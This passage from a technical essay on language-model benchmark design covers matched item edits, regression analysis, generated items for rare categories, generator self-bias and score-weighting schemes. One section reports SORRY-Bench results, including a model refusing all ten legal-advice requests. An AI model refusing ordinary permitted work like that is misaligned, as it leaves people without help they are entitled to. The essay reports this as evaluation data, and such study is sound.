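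The paraphrase edit gives some idea of how much editing alone lowers scores. Requiring a correct answer on the paraphrase as well lowers o3-mini's score by only 3 points, while requiring one on the scope edit lowers it by 17. This suggests that o3-mini often fails to identify what the negation applies to. However, paraphrasing leaves the answer unchanged, so a model could pass by repeating its original answer. A better control would change the answer without changing the negation. Small differences in the table also mean little. People score higher on the original and paraphrase together than on the original alone, which would be impossible if both scores covered the same items.

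The pattern of right and wrong answers within a bundle is often more informative than the pass rate. Gill and colleagues point out that a model that is right about the negated passage but wrong about the affirmative one has probably used a shortcut, while the opposite pattern suggests that it can't handle negation. A benchmark could report how often each pattern occurs.

### Regression on several features

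When nobody has written matched versions of the items, researchers can estimate the effects of several features at once with a regression. A typical formula for the probability p of a correct answer is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × ambiguous + b₂ × length + b₃ × rare words + u + v

"Ambiguous" is 1 for ambiguous items and 0 for others, so b₁ is the effect of ambiguity among items with the same length and share of rare words. The last two terms are *random effects*. Each item has its own u and each model its own v, much like easiness and ability in item response theory. Without u, the analysis would treat ten models' failures on one badly worded item as ten independent pieces of evidence. Cabrera and colleagues' regression adjusts for each model but not for each problem, so their estimate of the effect of length may be less certain than it seems.

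In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) used regressions to find out why people misread garden-path sentences. They built 69 sets of sentences around three possible causes. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the word order may mislead readers into thinking that the man hunted the deer. Readers may also assume this because people do hunt deer, or because "hunted" seems to need an object. The researchers therefore also moved the second clause to the front, replaced "deer" with "child", and used verbs such as "washed", which can mean "washed himself". Ten people answered each question, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?"

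People answered only 37% of these questions correctly. In sentences like the one about the deer, the misleading word order reduced the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.46, which would take someone from a 50% chance of being right to 39%, but this effect was not quite significant. Having a plausible object reduced the log-odds by 2.13, which would take the same person from 50% to 11%. With verbs like "washed", the misleading word order reduced the log-odds by 1.51. The regressions had a random effect for each set, and most also let the effect of the tested feature vary between sets.

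These regressions describe people, but Amouyal and colleagues also gave the sentences to language models. Two of the models, both now old, scored as follows:

| Type of sentence | GPT-4o, garden path | GPT-4o, reordered | o1-preview, garden path | o1-preview, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible object ("hunted the deer") | 17% | 12% | 68% | 44% |
| Implausible object ("hunted the child") | 79% | 83% | 89% | 92% |
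| Verb like "washed" | 38% | 71% | 92% | 99% |

GPT-4o scored 17% on sentences like the one about the deer, but it did even worse when the new order removed the garden path. The low score therefore doesn't show that it couldn't handle garden paths. Part of the problem is the answer key, which counts "yes" as wrong because the sentence doesn't state that the man hunted the deer. The researchers acknowledge that the best answer is "not necessarily". The garden path clearly causes many of GPT-4o's errors only with verbs like "washed".

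The size of the gap also depends on how much the model reasons before it answers. In the same researchers' follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), GPT-5 at low reasoning effort averaged 46.8% on four kinds of garden-path sentence and 93.7% on three other difficult structures. At high effort, its garden-path score rose to nearly 90%, while the other score hardly changed.

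Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, told nine models that a familiar Chinese word had a new meaning, for example that the word for "programmer" meant "apple", and asked for English translations of sentences containing it. They then fitted a regression to the models' output. For a given model and word, a sentence that suited the new meaning, such as one about ripeness, multiplied the odds of the model using that meaning by 8.3. Choosing a rare word instead of a common one multiplied them by 2.1. Overall, the models used the new meaning for 86% of the sentences that suited it and 64% of the others. These raw percentages imply a multiple of only 3.4, partly because they include models such as Gemma-3-27B, which used the new meaning 98% of the time and had little room to change.

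Wu and colleagues could separate these effects because they varied each feature independently. They point out that such features tend to vary together in real translations. If all the scopal items in a benchmark are long and all the others are short, regression can't show whether scope or length causes the errors. Regression also can't adjust for a feature that nobody measured, such as how obscure an item's subject is.

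Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. Cabrera and colleagues found that models failed more often on problems with longer worked solutions, although the models never saw the solutions. Solution length probably reflects how much reasoning a problem needs. A regression that adjusted for solution length could make a topic look easy when its problems are hard because they take many steps.

### Inserting the phenomenon directly

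Researchers can also add ambiguity to text themselves and measure what changes. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) did this to collections of recipes and children's stories used to train small language models. They replaced pairs of words with single invented words. "Structalade" replaced both "structure" and "marmalade", so it had two unrelated meanings. "Papango" replaced "papaya" and "mango", making it a vague word for either fruit. They prepared 50 versions of the text, two unmodified and the rest with up to 50 invented words each, and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch three times on each version.

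With at least 20 invented words, the models became better at predicting the next piece of text, mostly because each invented word replaced two real ones, which made the vocabulary smaller. When the researchers replaced only half of the occurrences, so that the real words remained in use, overall accuracy didn't change significantly, even though the models were less accurate on passages containing the invented ambiguous words than on passages without them. The vague words did not have this effect.

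That local result still comes from comparing different passages, and the ones about structures or marmalade may have been harder before anyone changed them. A better comparison would use the same passages in their original wording, with a model trained on the unmodified text. The invented words may also affect accuracy for a reason unrelated to meaning. The models process text in pieces, and "structalade" takes several, the last of which are easy to predict from the first.

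Artificial words may not behave like natural ones either. Regneri and colleagues chose words with very different meanings to merge, and by their measure the merged words were more ambiguous than ordinary words with several unrelated meanings. They note that they studied only one kind of ambiguity, in small models. Merging words can't create a scopal or syntactic ambiguity, so the method covers only part of a taxonomy like Li and colleagues'.

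Training new models is also too much work for most benchmark designers. Wu and colleagues' method works with existing models because the prompt supplies the new meaning. When they wrote that a word "may mean" something new instead of "means", both meanings became possible, and the models relied more on context. The gap between sentences that suited the new meaning and those that suited the old one grew from 22 to 36 points. But in the main experiment, seven of the nine models usually chose the new meaning even when told to ignore it, so the test partly measures how models treat instructions. A meaning just read in a prompt also may not compete with the familiar one the way two meanings learned in training would.

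## Adding items to rare categories

Adding items to a rare category can make its score more precise but less accurate. The risk is greatest when only the rare categories get new items, because any difference between old and new items then looks like a difference between categories.

### Rare compared with what?

Li and colleagues planned to add examples of "underrepresented" ambiguity types to AmbiEnt, but they did not say what share each type should have. If all eleven types were equally common, each would have about 53 of AmbiEnt's roughly 579 ambiguous items. Figurative ambiguity has only an estimated 11 items.

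A dataset could instead match the mix of ambiguity types in ordinary language. AmbiEnt doesn't show what that mix is, because its own mix reflects the model that wrote most of the items, the prompts the model was given, and the filtering that followed. Annotators and researchers discarded 43% of the generated pairs they examined. In one published prompt, every example hints at something without stating it, which probably led InstructGPT to produce more pragmatic ambiguity. If many prompts were like this, they would help explain why nearly half of the tags are pragmatic.

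Companies usually care most about the inputs their own model receives. Suppose a company reads 1,000 user requests and finds that 40 are ambiguous, 20 of them because of an unclear pronoun. Coreference then makes up about half of the ambiguity in its requests (Wilson interval 35% to 65%), compared with 2.9% of the tags in AmbiEnt. Coreference most needs this company's attention, even though figurative ambiguity is rarer in AmbiEnt.

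A category needs new items only when it has too few to measure the model's accuracy, as with the 11 figurative items. If a category has 300 items but counts for too little in the total, changing its weight is enough.

### How new items can hide a weakness

Suppose a model answers 5 of 11 figurative items correctly (45%) and scores about 75% in most other categories. To measure this more precisely, the designers have a language model generate 189 more figurative items, and the tested model gets 141 of them right (75%). The category's score is now 146 out of 200 (73%), and its Wilson interval has narrowed from 21–72% to 66–79%. The report no longer shows figurative language as a weakness.

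The 11 original items may have been unusually hard by chance, in which case the new score is the better one. But the generated items may also be easier than the originals, and the model could still be weak at the kind of figurative language the benchmark was designed to test. We can't tell which from the combined score, because generated items make up 94.5% of the category. Scoring the two sets separately helps only a little, because with 11 original items, the true difference between the sets could be anything from almost nothing to more than 50 points.

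The underlying problem is that category and item origin are confounded. Nearly all the figurative items are generated, and none of the others are. Generating another thousand figurative items would not help. The designers need some generated items in a common category as well, made in the same way:

| | Original items | Generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative | 5 of 11 (45%) | 141 of 189 (75%) |
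| Pragmatic | 207 of 259 (80%) | 166 of 189 (88%) |

The generated pragmatic items are 8 points easier than the originals. Among the generated items, the model scores 13 points lower on figurative items than on pragmatic ones, with an interval of 5 to 21 points. So the weakness is real, though probably smaller than it appeared from the original 11 items. If generation also makes figurative items 8 points easier, the model's accuracy on figurative items like the originals is about 67%.

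A recent benchmark has almost the same problem. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, tested how well models answer business questions using documents that a search system has found. The questions came from real users, but some kinds of flawed search results were rare in the company's records, so the researchers constructed most of them:

| Problem with the documents | Natural cases | Constructed cases |
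|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant material | 447 | 0 |
| Missing information | 12 | 215 |
| Conflicting statements | 27 | 282 |

Comparing the first category with the other two therefore also means comparing natural cases with constructed ones. Miao and colleagues published these counts and checked whether models recognised natural and constructed conflicts at different rates. On average, models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the constructed ones. They call the two rates equivalent because the interval for the difference stays within 20 points of zero.

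That margin is generous, since many gaps between categories are smaller than 20 points. The analysis also treats the models, not the conflicts, as the sample, so it is some evidence that other models would show a similar pattern on these 27 natural conflicts, but not that another 27 would be equally hard. On a different measure, the documents supported an average of 82.7% of a response's claims for natural conflicts and 68.4% for constructed ones. The paper reports no such comparison for missing information, which has only 12 natural cases.

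### Valid but easier

To find out what changes when a model writes the items, Gill and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, to recreate parts of two human-written tests. These were CondaQA, the negation test, and DROP, whose questions about Wikipedia passages require counting, comparison or arithmetic.

GPT-4 Turbo did poorly with the instructions given to the original crowdworkers, so the researchers wrote new prompts that divided the work into steps. For CondaQA, the model first identified what a passage negated, then considered what followed from the negation, and finally wrote a question. Only 6 of 16 sampled questions (37.5%) were valid, meaning they met the original guidelines. The researchers then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. One check rejected questions that merely restated the negation.

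With these checks, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions valid. For DROP, which needed different prompts and checks, the figure was 88.7% of about 100 questions. All 16 DROP questions in an earlier pilot had been valid, so the pilot overestimated the share of valid questions.

Sixteen language-processing researchers compared human-written and generated material side by side, in random order, and chose whichever better met the guidelines. They chose the generated version more often in five of six comparisons. They also judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated material was simpler and followed the guidelines more literally.

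They then tested five models on both versions. On the generated side, they used only items that one of them considered valid and for which at least two of three new annotators gave the same answer. Generating items was cheap, but collecting these answers cost $1,744. The CondaQA columns below give the share of bundles with all four answers right, and the DROP columns measure how closely the model's answers match the accepted ones, from 0 to 100:

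| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions than on the original ones, and the order of the models stayed the same. Part of this gap exists because DROP excludes any question that an early reading model could answer, and Gill and colleagues did not apply that filter.

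On CondaQA, three models scored higher on the generated bundles, but Llama fell from first place to last. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that generated items are easier. The percentages appear to come from only 43 human-written and 44 generated bundles, so each score could be off by about 15 points, and chance may explain some of the reordering.

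The size of the effect also seems to depend on the phenomenon. When models had to answer correctly on both the original passage and the scope edit, which changes what the negation applies to, four of the five scored 9 to 15 points higher on the generated version. With the paraphrase edit, two of those four gained less than a point. The samples are again small, but if the pattern is real, generation reduces difficulty more for some phenomena than for others. Adding generated items to one common category would then correct only part of the problem.

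### Similar rankings at different levels

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) seems to contradict these results. Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from the passages used in 12 existing datasets and compared how 13 models did on the generated questions and on the human-written ones. The models ranked in almost the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

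This figure is for multiple-choice questions written by a mix of five models. For open-ended questions it was 0.61. When a single model wrote the multiple-choice questions, the correlation ranged from 0.25 for the small Llama 3.2 3B to 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick. For most datasets, a model had also rewritten the human-written questions to make sense without the passage and had supplied the wrong answer options. The 13 models tested ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.1, and such different models are easier to rank than the five that Gill and colleagues tested.

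Even a perfect rank correlation would not make it safe to add generated items to one category. If generated figurative items raise every model's score by 20 points, the order of the models stays the same, but figurative language looks 20 points easier than it is. In an extreme case, Majurski and Matuszek found that nearly all models scored close to 100% on the questions written by GPT-4.1 mini. Generators that wrote very long questions tended to produce easier tests, perhaps because the extra detail helped the models find the answer.

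For *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) had 25 models write nearly 63,000 documents on assigned subjects, then used the documents to test software that sorts texts by subject. The ranking of 24 such systems was similar to their ranking on passages from old books (a correlation of 0.87) and on library catalogue records (0.77). But one simple classifier, trained and tested separately on each collection, scored 0.88 on the generated documents, 0.51 on the books and 0.56 on the catalogue records, where 1 is perfect.

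The subject's name appeared in the first 200 words of 19% of the generated documents, compared with 6% of the book passages. Deleting words that gave away the label lowered scores by about 3 points on the generated documents and 1 point on the books, so this difference explains only a little of the gap. Early mentions of the subject are also hard to prevent. Bommarito tried instructing the writing models not to use the topic words as labels. For one model, the share of documents containing those words fell from 82% to 4%, but in a blind check of two models' output, documents covered their assigned topics about 12 points less often.

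Ambiguity items could have the same problem. A model asked for scopal ambiguities may put "every" and "a" in each sentence, which makes the type easy to spot. If the designers forbid those words, it may write sentences that aren't ambiguous.

### When a model takes its own test

A generated test may also favour the model that wrote it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models each write a mathematics test and a language understanding test, then gave every test to all seven. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the group's average on the same test. They defined self-bias as

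self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group's average is 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 adds about 6 points to the score of the model that wrote the test.

To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. A model's advantage was 0.021 when it only rephrased human-written mathematics questions, 0.025 when it chose what to ask but another model reworded and answered the questions, and 0.092 when it only supplied the answer key for human-written questions. A model that puts a wrong answer in the key often makes the same mistake when it takes the test, and gets credit for it.

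This suggests that human answer keys remove most of the bias. The results from Gill and colleagues, who used answers supplied by people, are consistent with this. GPT-4 Turbo, which had written the items, gained 6 points on the CondaQA bundles, less than GPT-4o or o3-mini. Its gain on DROP was not unusual either.

When human labels are too expensive, researchers can use several models instead. Yuan and colleagues had the models rephrase one another's questions, used the models' answers to correct the labels, and gave more weight to the tests that agreed best with the combined result. The average correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't ensure that generated items are as hard as the originals.

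### Duplicates, familiar examples and bad labels

Templates can fill a category quickly. "Every student read two poems" can become hundreds of scopal items about nurses and patients or chefs and recipes. But suppose 189 items come from nine templates of 21 sentences each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then only 189 / (1 + 20 × 0.5), or about 17 independent items.

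Language models repeat themselves too. Liu and colleagues removed many pairs in which InstructGPT had written exactly the same premise, about a woman called Mary who wants to try every country's food. Near-duplicates also cause trouble when researchers train on part of a dataset and test on the rest. In a pilot for *SHELF*, eight models each wrote a document from each of 600 briefs. A split that ignored the briefs put documents from 598 of them on both sides. Bommarito solved this by keeping all documents from the same brief on one side.

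Textbooks are another source, since linguists have collected good examples of every type. But if designers fill only the rare types with famous sentences, those types will look easier than they are. For example, Li and colleagues illustrate idiomatic ambiguity with "kick the bucket", a phrase a language model has almost certainly read explanations of. Bommarito cites an earlier study in which accuracy fell by up to eight points when a new test replaced a familiar one of the same kind.

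Designers who worry that new items are too easy may keep only those that a current model gets wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70% of the candidate items correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the designers keep only the items the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% on them and the second still scores 70%. Filtering only the rare categories this way would make the first model, and probably similar models, look weaker in those categories than they are.

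Labels may also be less reliable for rare types, because annotators get less practice with them and the distinctions are often subtle. When four members of the AmbiEnt team labelled the same 50 items, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and only 0.44 for neutral. Liu and colleagues did not report agreement by ambiguity type. If 15% of the labels are wrong in a rare category and 3% are wrong elsewhere, a model that is always right will score 85% and 97%, so the breakdown will show a false 12-point weakness in the rare category.

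### A safer way to add items

Designers should first look for more items from the original source. For AmbiEnt, 14,210 generated pairs passed the automatic filters but never went to annotators. If each type is about as common among them as in the finished dataset, these pairs could yield about 250 more syntactic items and, very roughly, 50 more figurative ones. Because the pairs have the same origin as most of the existing items, adding them would not confound origin with category.

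Reading 14,210 pairs would be slow. A model could make a shortlist, but it would probably favour the most obvious cases, so people should also read a random sample of the pairs it left out.

Other datasets are the next place to look for more items, though their items may differ in style. AmbiEnt already has a few items from other datasets. For example, its item about Jenny and Zoe solving a puzzle comes from DistNLI, an artificial dataset about joint and separate action. If most of AmbiEnt's collective/distributive items come from DistNLI, that type is already confounded with the source of its items.

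When existing sources run out, designers can write or generate new items, using the same method for the rare categories and at least two or three common ones. Several common categories are better than one because the effect of an item's origin on scores may vary by phenomenon. The common categories need fewer new items than the rare ones. For example, with 259 original pragmatic items, 100 new ones are enough to estimate the effect of origin in that category to within about 9 points.

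Each item's record should include its source or writer and, where relevant, the model, prompt and template. If several people or models write items, each should contribute to every category. Bommarito did this in a subset of 18,345 documents, where 15 models wrote from the same briefs. In that subset, a document's subject is almost unrelated to which model wrote it (an association of 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1).

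Annotators should then check old and new items in one shuffled set, without knowing where an item came from or which type its writer intended. A few decoys help measure how lenient the annotators are. Liu and colleagues showed crowdworkers the true readings of ambiguous sentences mixed with decoys made by translating the sentences into Yorùbá and back. The crowdworkers accepted 96.7% of the true readings as possible, but also 46.7% of the decoys. Some decoys were faithful paraphrases, so not all of these acceptances were mistakes. Published results should include the share of items that annotators reject for each category and origin.

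People who know the setting can also judge whether items are realistic. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) lists coverage, diversity, realistic content and realistic style among its criteria for generated tests. Experts' knowledge guided the generation of test items about how social workers use AI, and social workers found these items more realistic than those from a simpler method.

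Language models are a poor substitute for such judges. In a blind comparison in *CHIMERA* (2026), two models ranked generated mathematics and physics problems above problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult human-written test. Favourable ratings don't guarantee that items are difficult, as the preferences of the 16 researchers in the CondaQA and DROP comparison also show. To measure difficulty, designers have to run several models on the old and new items and compare the scores.

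Evaluators should report scores on old and new items separately, as in the table of figurative and pragmatic items above, with the number of items in each cell. A combined score is reasonable only if models score about the same on old and new items in categories that have plenty of both.

### A benchmark balanced by design

*SORRY-Bench* tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built it to be balanced from the start instead of repairing an unbalanced benchmark. They used GPT-4 to sort 3,656 requests from ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found less than a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud. They argued that failures in a neglected category can be just as harmful as those in a well-covered one, which is a good reason to cover categories equally, however often users make each kind of request.

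Nine people collected ten requests for each category, 440 in all. They took suitable ones from the earlier datasets, editing them where necessary, and wrote new ones to fill the gaps. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to earlier requests, and about 49 more are close copies.

All 440 requests, old and new, are phrased as instructions. The researchers also rewrote each request in 20 other ways, such as in slang, with misspellings or in another language, so every category has the same mix of styles. Both choices reduce the risk of mistaking the effects of style for differences between topics. Style had a large effect. Adding technical terms raised the share of requests that models fulfilled by 8 to 19 points in all eight models tested, and turning instructions into questions lowered Mistral 7B's share from 67% to 54%.

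Each collector handled about five categories alone, so differences between collectors could look like differences between categories. A collector who chose milder requests than the others would have made models seem less likely to refuse requests in those categories. Dividing every category among several collectors would have avoided this with little extra work.

Having ten requests in every category revealed some large differences. Most of the 56 models gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten requests. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice about adult content and refused all ten requests for sexually explicit writing, which matched the rules OpenAI had published. Ten requests are too few to detect smaller differences reliably. If a model fulfils none of the ten, the Wilson interval for its true fulfilment rate runs from 0 to 28%, and if it fulfils five, from 24% to 76%.

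Balancing the categories probably had little effect on which models looked safest overall. Xie and colleagues compared results for 24 models with those from four other safety benchmarks and found broadly similar trends, although differences in settings make the comparison rough. Balancing mainly made the category results more useful, because developers could see whether a model refused the kinds of request they cared about.

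## Computing an overall score after rebalancing

Adding items to a rare category changes a benchmark's total score even if no model changes. It can also change which model scores highest.

Suppose model X correctly answers 90% of common items and 40% of rare ones, and model Y correctly answers 86% and 60%. In a benchmark with 950 common items and 50 rare ones, X leads 87.5% to 84.7%. If the designers add 900 rare items so that both categories are the same size, Y leads 73% to 65%.

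X scores 4 points higher than Y on common items and 20 points lower on rare ones. If rare items make up a share w of the benchmark, X's overall lead in points is 4(1 − w) − 20w, or 4 − 24w, which is zero when w is one sixth. If the designers start with 950 common items and 50 rare ones, X and Y would tie after they add 140 rare items. Adding only 100 would leave X ahead, while adding 200 would put Y ahead.

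### Three ways to average

The number of items in each category doesn't have to decide the weights. The *micro-average* counts every item equally, so it is the weighted sum introduced at the start, Σ (N_c / N) × a_c, where N_c / N is a category's share of the items and a_c the model's accuracy in it. The *macro-average* counts each of the C categories equally:

macro-average = (1 / C) × Σ a_c

The third option is to state a target mix, with a share q_c for each category, and weight the accuracies accordingly:

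target-weighted average = Σ q_c × a_c

The shares must add up to 1. The other two averages are special cases, with q_c equal to N_c/N or to 1/C. The choice of shares can change the overall score a lot, as with the registry study's 89.6% and 84.0%.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates the target mix, which defines what a score means, from the sampling mix, which determines where the data come from. Once designers have fixed the target, they can add any number of rare items without changing the meaning of the total. With a 95/5 target, X's expected score is 87.5% whether the benchmark has 50 rare items or 950, as long as the new items are as hard as the old ones.

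A company can estimate its target mix from its own records. If 20 of 200 sampled requests are of the rare kind, the estimated share is 10%, with a Wilson interval of 7% to 15%. The whole interval is below one sixth, so X is the better choice for this company if the accuracies are right. Checking the two ends of the interval is enough, because the difference between two weighted totals changes linearly with the mix. The same reasoning works with many categories, since a model that leads under several mixes also leads under any blend of them.

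### What extra weight does to the uncertainty

A total that relies heavily on a small category is as uncertain as that category's score. If the items are independent, the standard error of a weighted total is

√(Σ q_c² × a_c(1 − a_c) / N_c)

For model X, with 950 common items and 50 rare ones, the standard error is 1.0 point for the micro-average and 3.5 points for the macro-average, so the 95% interval widens from about ±2 points to ±7. The 50 rare items contribute 98% of the macro-average's variance, so another thousand common items would hardly narrow its interval.

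Y's 8-point lead under equal weights is therefore less convincing than it looks. If the two models' successes are unrelated, the interval for the lead runs from −2 to 18 points. With 500 rare items, it would narrow to 5 to 11 points.

Sampling theory also says how to divide a fixed budget. Hait restates the classical rule, which makes the number of items in each category proportional to

q_c × √(a_c(1 − a_c)) / √(cost of one item)

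If common and rare items have equal total weight and cost the same per item, the best 1,000-item test for model X has about 380 common items and 620 rare ones. An even split is almost as good, with a standard error of 1.28 points instead of 1.25. If a rare item costs four times as much to write and check, the best test has more common items than rare ones (55% to 45%). The best split depends on accuracies that designers don't know in advance and that differ between models, so an even split is a sensible start for an equally weighted total.

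Reweighting also makes the overall score depend on the tags. Retagging items can change a macro-average but not a micro-average. In the earlier example of a poor tagger, the tagging mistakes would raise the macro-average from 70% to 80%. A team that plans to give a rare category a large weight should therefore check the tags by hand.

Partial pooling reduces the noise from small categories, but it can undo the reweighting. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the sensory qualities of products such as foods, has 24 categories with only 5 to 18 products each. Its pooled total is close to the micro-average because pooling moves the category scores about 91% of the way to an overall mean that gives larger categories more weight.

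### Equal weights need a reason

The weights in a macro-average depend on how someone drew up the list of categories, even though nobody chooses the weights directly. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. One category, histone modifications, has 30 tasks, and another, chromatin accessibility, has one. In the macro-average, that one task counts for as much as the 30 histone tasks combined. Enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that boost gene activity, have two categories, one of them for mouse enhancers. Together these make up 2/13 of the total, or 15%. Merging them would cut that to 1/12, or 8%, without changing any task's results.

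Ledneva and colleagues weight categories equally to avoid favouring those with many tasks, and because they treat each category as a unit of biological interest. That is a fair argument against the micro-average, but it isn't a reason to count enhancers twice.

AmbiEnt would be a more extreme case. If its six named ambiguity types had equal weights, figurative ambiguity would account for a sixth of the total score with only an estimated 11 items. One more correct answer on a figurative item would add 1.5 points to the total, about 24 times as much as one more correct answer on a pragmatic item.

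Weighting categories equally makes sense when a failure in any of them is about equally bad, as *SORRY-Bench* argues for unsafe requests. Weighting by item count makes sense when the items are a fair sample of the work a model will do. If neither condition holds, designers can publish the category scores without a total, or show the total under two or three sets of weights.

### BenchHub: letting users set the mix

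*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* describes BenchHub, a system that tries to make the mix of test items explicit. It combines 839,000 items in ten languages from 54 benchmarks. A language model tags each item by subject (six broad and 64 narrow), by skill (knowledge, reasoning or value judgements) and by whether it concerns a particular culture. Each dataset also has labels for its task, its answer format and whether the model being tested needs tools such as a calculator. Users can then pick the items that suit their purpose.

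The tags show that benchmarks with similar aims can have very different contents. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena but more than half of MMLU. KMMLU, a Korean test in the style of MMLU, is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model may score lower on KMMLU than on MMLU because of the subjects as well as the language.

The researchers tested 15 open models on 32,954 English items and 21,541 Korean ones. The near-tied pairs mentioned earlier had English totals within 5 points of each other, with median gaps of 1.24 points overall and 4.70 by subject. The subject figure averages the absolute gaps across subjects, so chance inflates it somewhat because differences in opposite directions can't cancel out. But with an average of about 5,500 items per subject, chance is unlikely to explain most of it. In 29.5% of all model pairs, the model that was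 ahead in science was behind in the art and sports category.

To measure the effect of the mix, they ran 100 simulations, drawing test sets of 1,000 items in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, with the subject mix of Chatbot Arena, and with that of MixEval, another general benchmark. A model's accuracy varied across the four methods by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, and by as much as 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. Two models with the same ability could therefore score several points apart if their developers tested them on different mixes.

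This is weaker evidence that the mix changes which model is best. If a mix is harder for every model, all the scores fall and the order can stay the same. The researchers found statistically significant changes in a model's ranks in 53.3% of the English comparisons between methods, but with this many simulations even a small shift can be significant. They acknowledge that the overall shape of the leaderboard can stay the same.

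They also built test sets for five imaginary products. For a mathematics teaching assistant in Korea, they gave 60% of the weight to mathematics and statistics, 10% to education and 30% to items about Korean culture. For an English legal chatbot, they gave equal weight to items on law, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B came first on the legal mix, although Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B came first on a general one.

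The legal example shows why custom weights need care, since only the first of its three parts is restricted to law. Qwen3-30B-A3B won largely because of its reasoning score, which was 74.4% against 68.2% for Qwen3-Next. On the law items alone it came fifth, with 63.8%, while Llama 3 70B came first, with 67.7%. A law firm might want a model that reasons well in general, but it should first find out whether reasoning about other subjects predicts reasoning about law.

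When users choose their own weights, they can also easily pick a mix that favours a particular model. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* acknowledges this risk and recommends documenting how users built each test set. Documentation helps, but it doesn't show how many other mixes they tried first. Fixing the weights before testing any model is better protection.

### How often rankings survive

Other studies suggest that reasonable changes in weighting usually affect scores more than rankings. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could judge how urgently someone needs medical care, on four levels from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Its main test has 527 cases, each with a single correct level, and half are emergencies. Giving the four levels equal weight lowered every model's accuracy, which fits the finding that emergencies were generally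 the easiest cases.

The order of the models changed less. *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. It was 0.818, so 6 of the 66 pairs switched. No model moved by more than three places. The table compares this result with similar ones, using Spearman's rank correlation instead.

| Study | Models | Change of weights | Rank correlation |
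|---|---|---|---|
| Hait, using MMLU | 15 | From equal items to equal subjects | 1 |
| Ledneva and colleagues | 40 | From equal tasks to equal categories | 0.988 |
| Linzmayer and colleagues | 12 | From equal cases to equal urgency levels | 0.930 |
| *TasteBench* | 12 | From equal products to equal categories | 0.881 |

Hait also tried doubling the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects, and the ranking of all 15 models again stayed the same. The top model's score fell to 77.6%, from 79.6% when all items counted equally, but the model led the second by about 10 points under every weighting. In the genomics benchmark, the same five models were at the top under both averages, though two of them swapped places. Evo-1-131K shifted the most. It had been trained only on DNA from organisms such as bacteria, and its scores varied widely across categories.

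These correlations are high partly because the models differ widely in overall ability. In *AcuityBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.3% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.3%, and no reasonable mix is likely to reverse their order. But the models in second to sixth place were within about 3 points of one another. When Linzmayer and colleagues left out one source, a set of medical questions from Reddit, GPT-5-mini dropped from third to eighth. Leaving out a single source changed individual scores by as much as 13.5 points. A hospital could therefore use a public ranking to rule out the weakest models, but not to check whether a model meets a minimum accuracy.

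Even an overall ranking that stays the same after reweighting can obscure a model's strength in particular categories. The genomic model Enformer, for example, ranked in the middle overall but first on enhancers and two other categories.

If a model has the same accuracy in every category, changing the weights can't change its overall score. In a related test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues made their benchmarks less lopsided by removing items that were very similar to others. Scores stayed about the same on benchmarks where models performed evenly across subject areas. However, the researchers also removed the fewest items from those benchmarks, which made this result more likely.

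### Weights meant to steer developers

Besides describing models, the weights can influence what developers work on. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues proposed choosing them for that purpose in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (May 2026). They object that weighting all items equally means "implicitly treating every test item as equally valuable".

They model benchmarking as a game. A designer publishes the weights, and a lab then spends effort on whatever raises its score most cheaply. The lab dislikes risk, so it is reluctant to invest where the result depends on luck. For a single item, the best weight is

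v = x w / (x + r s)

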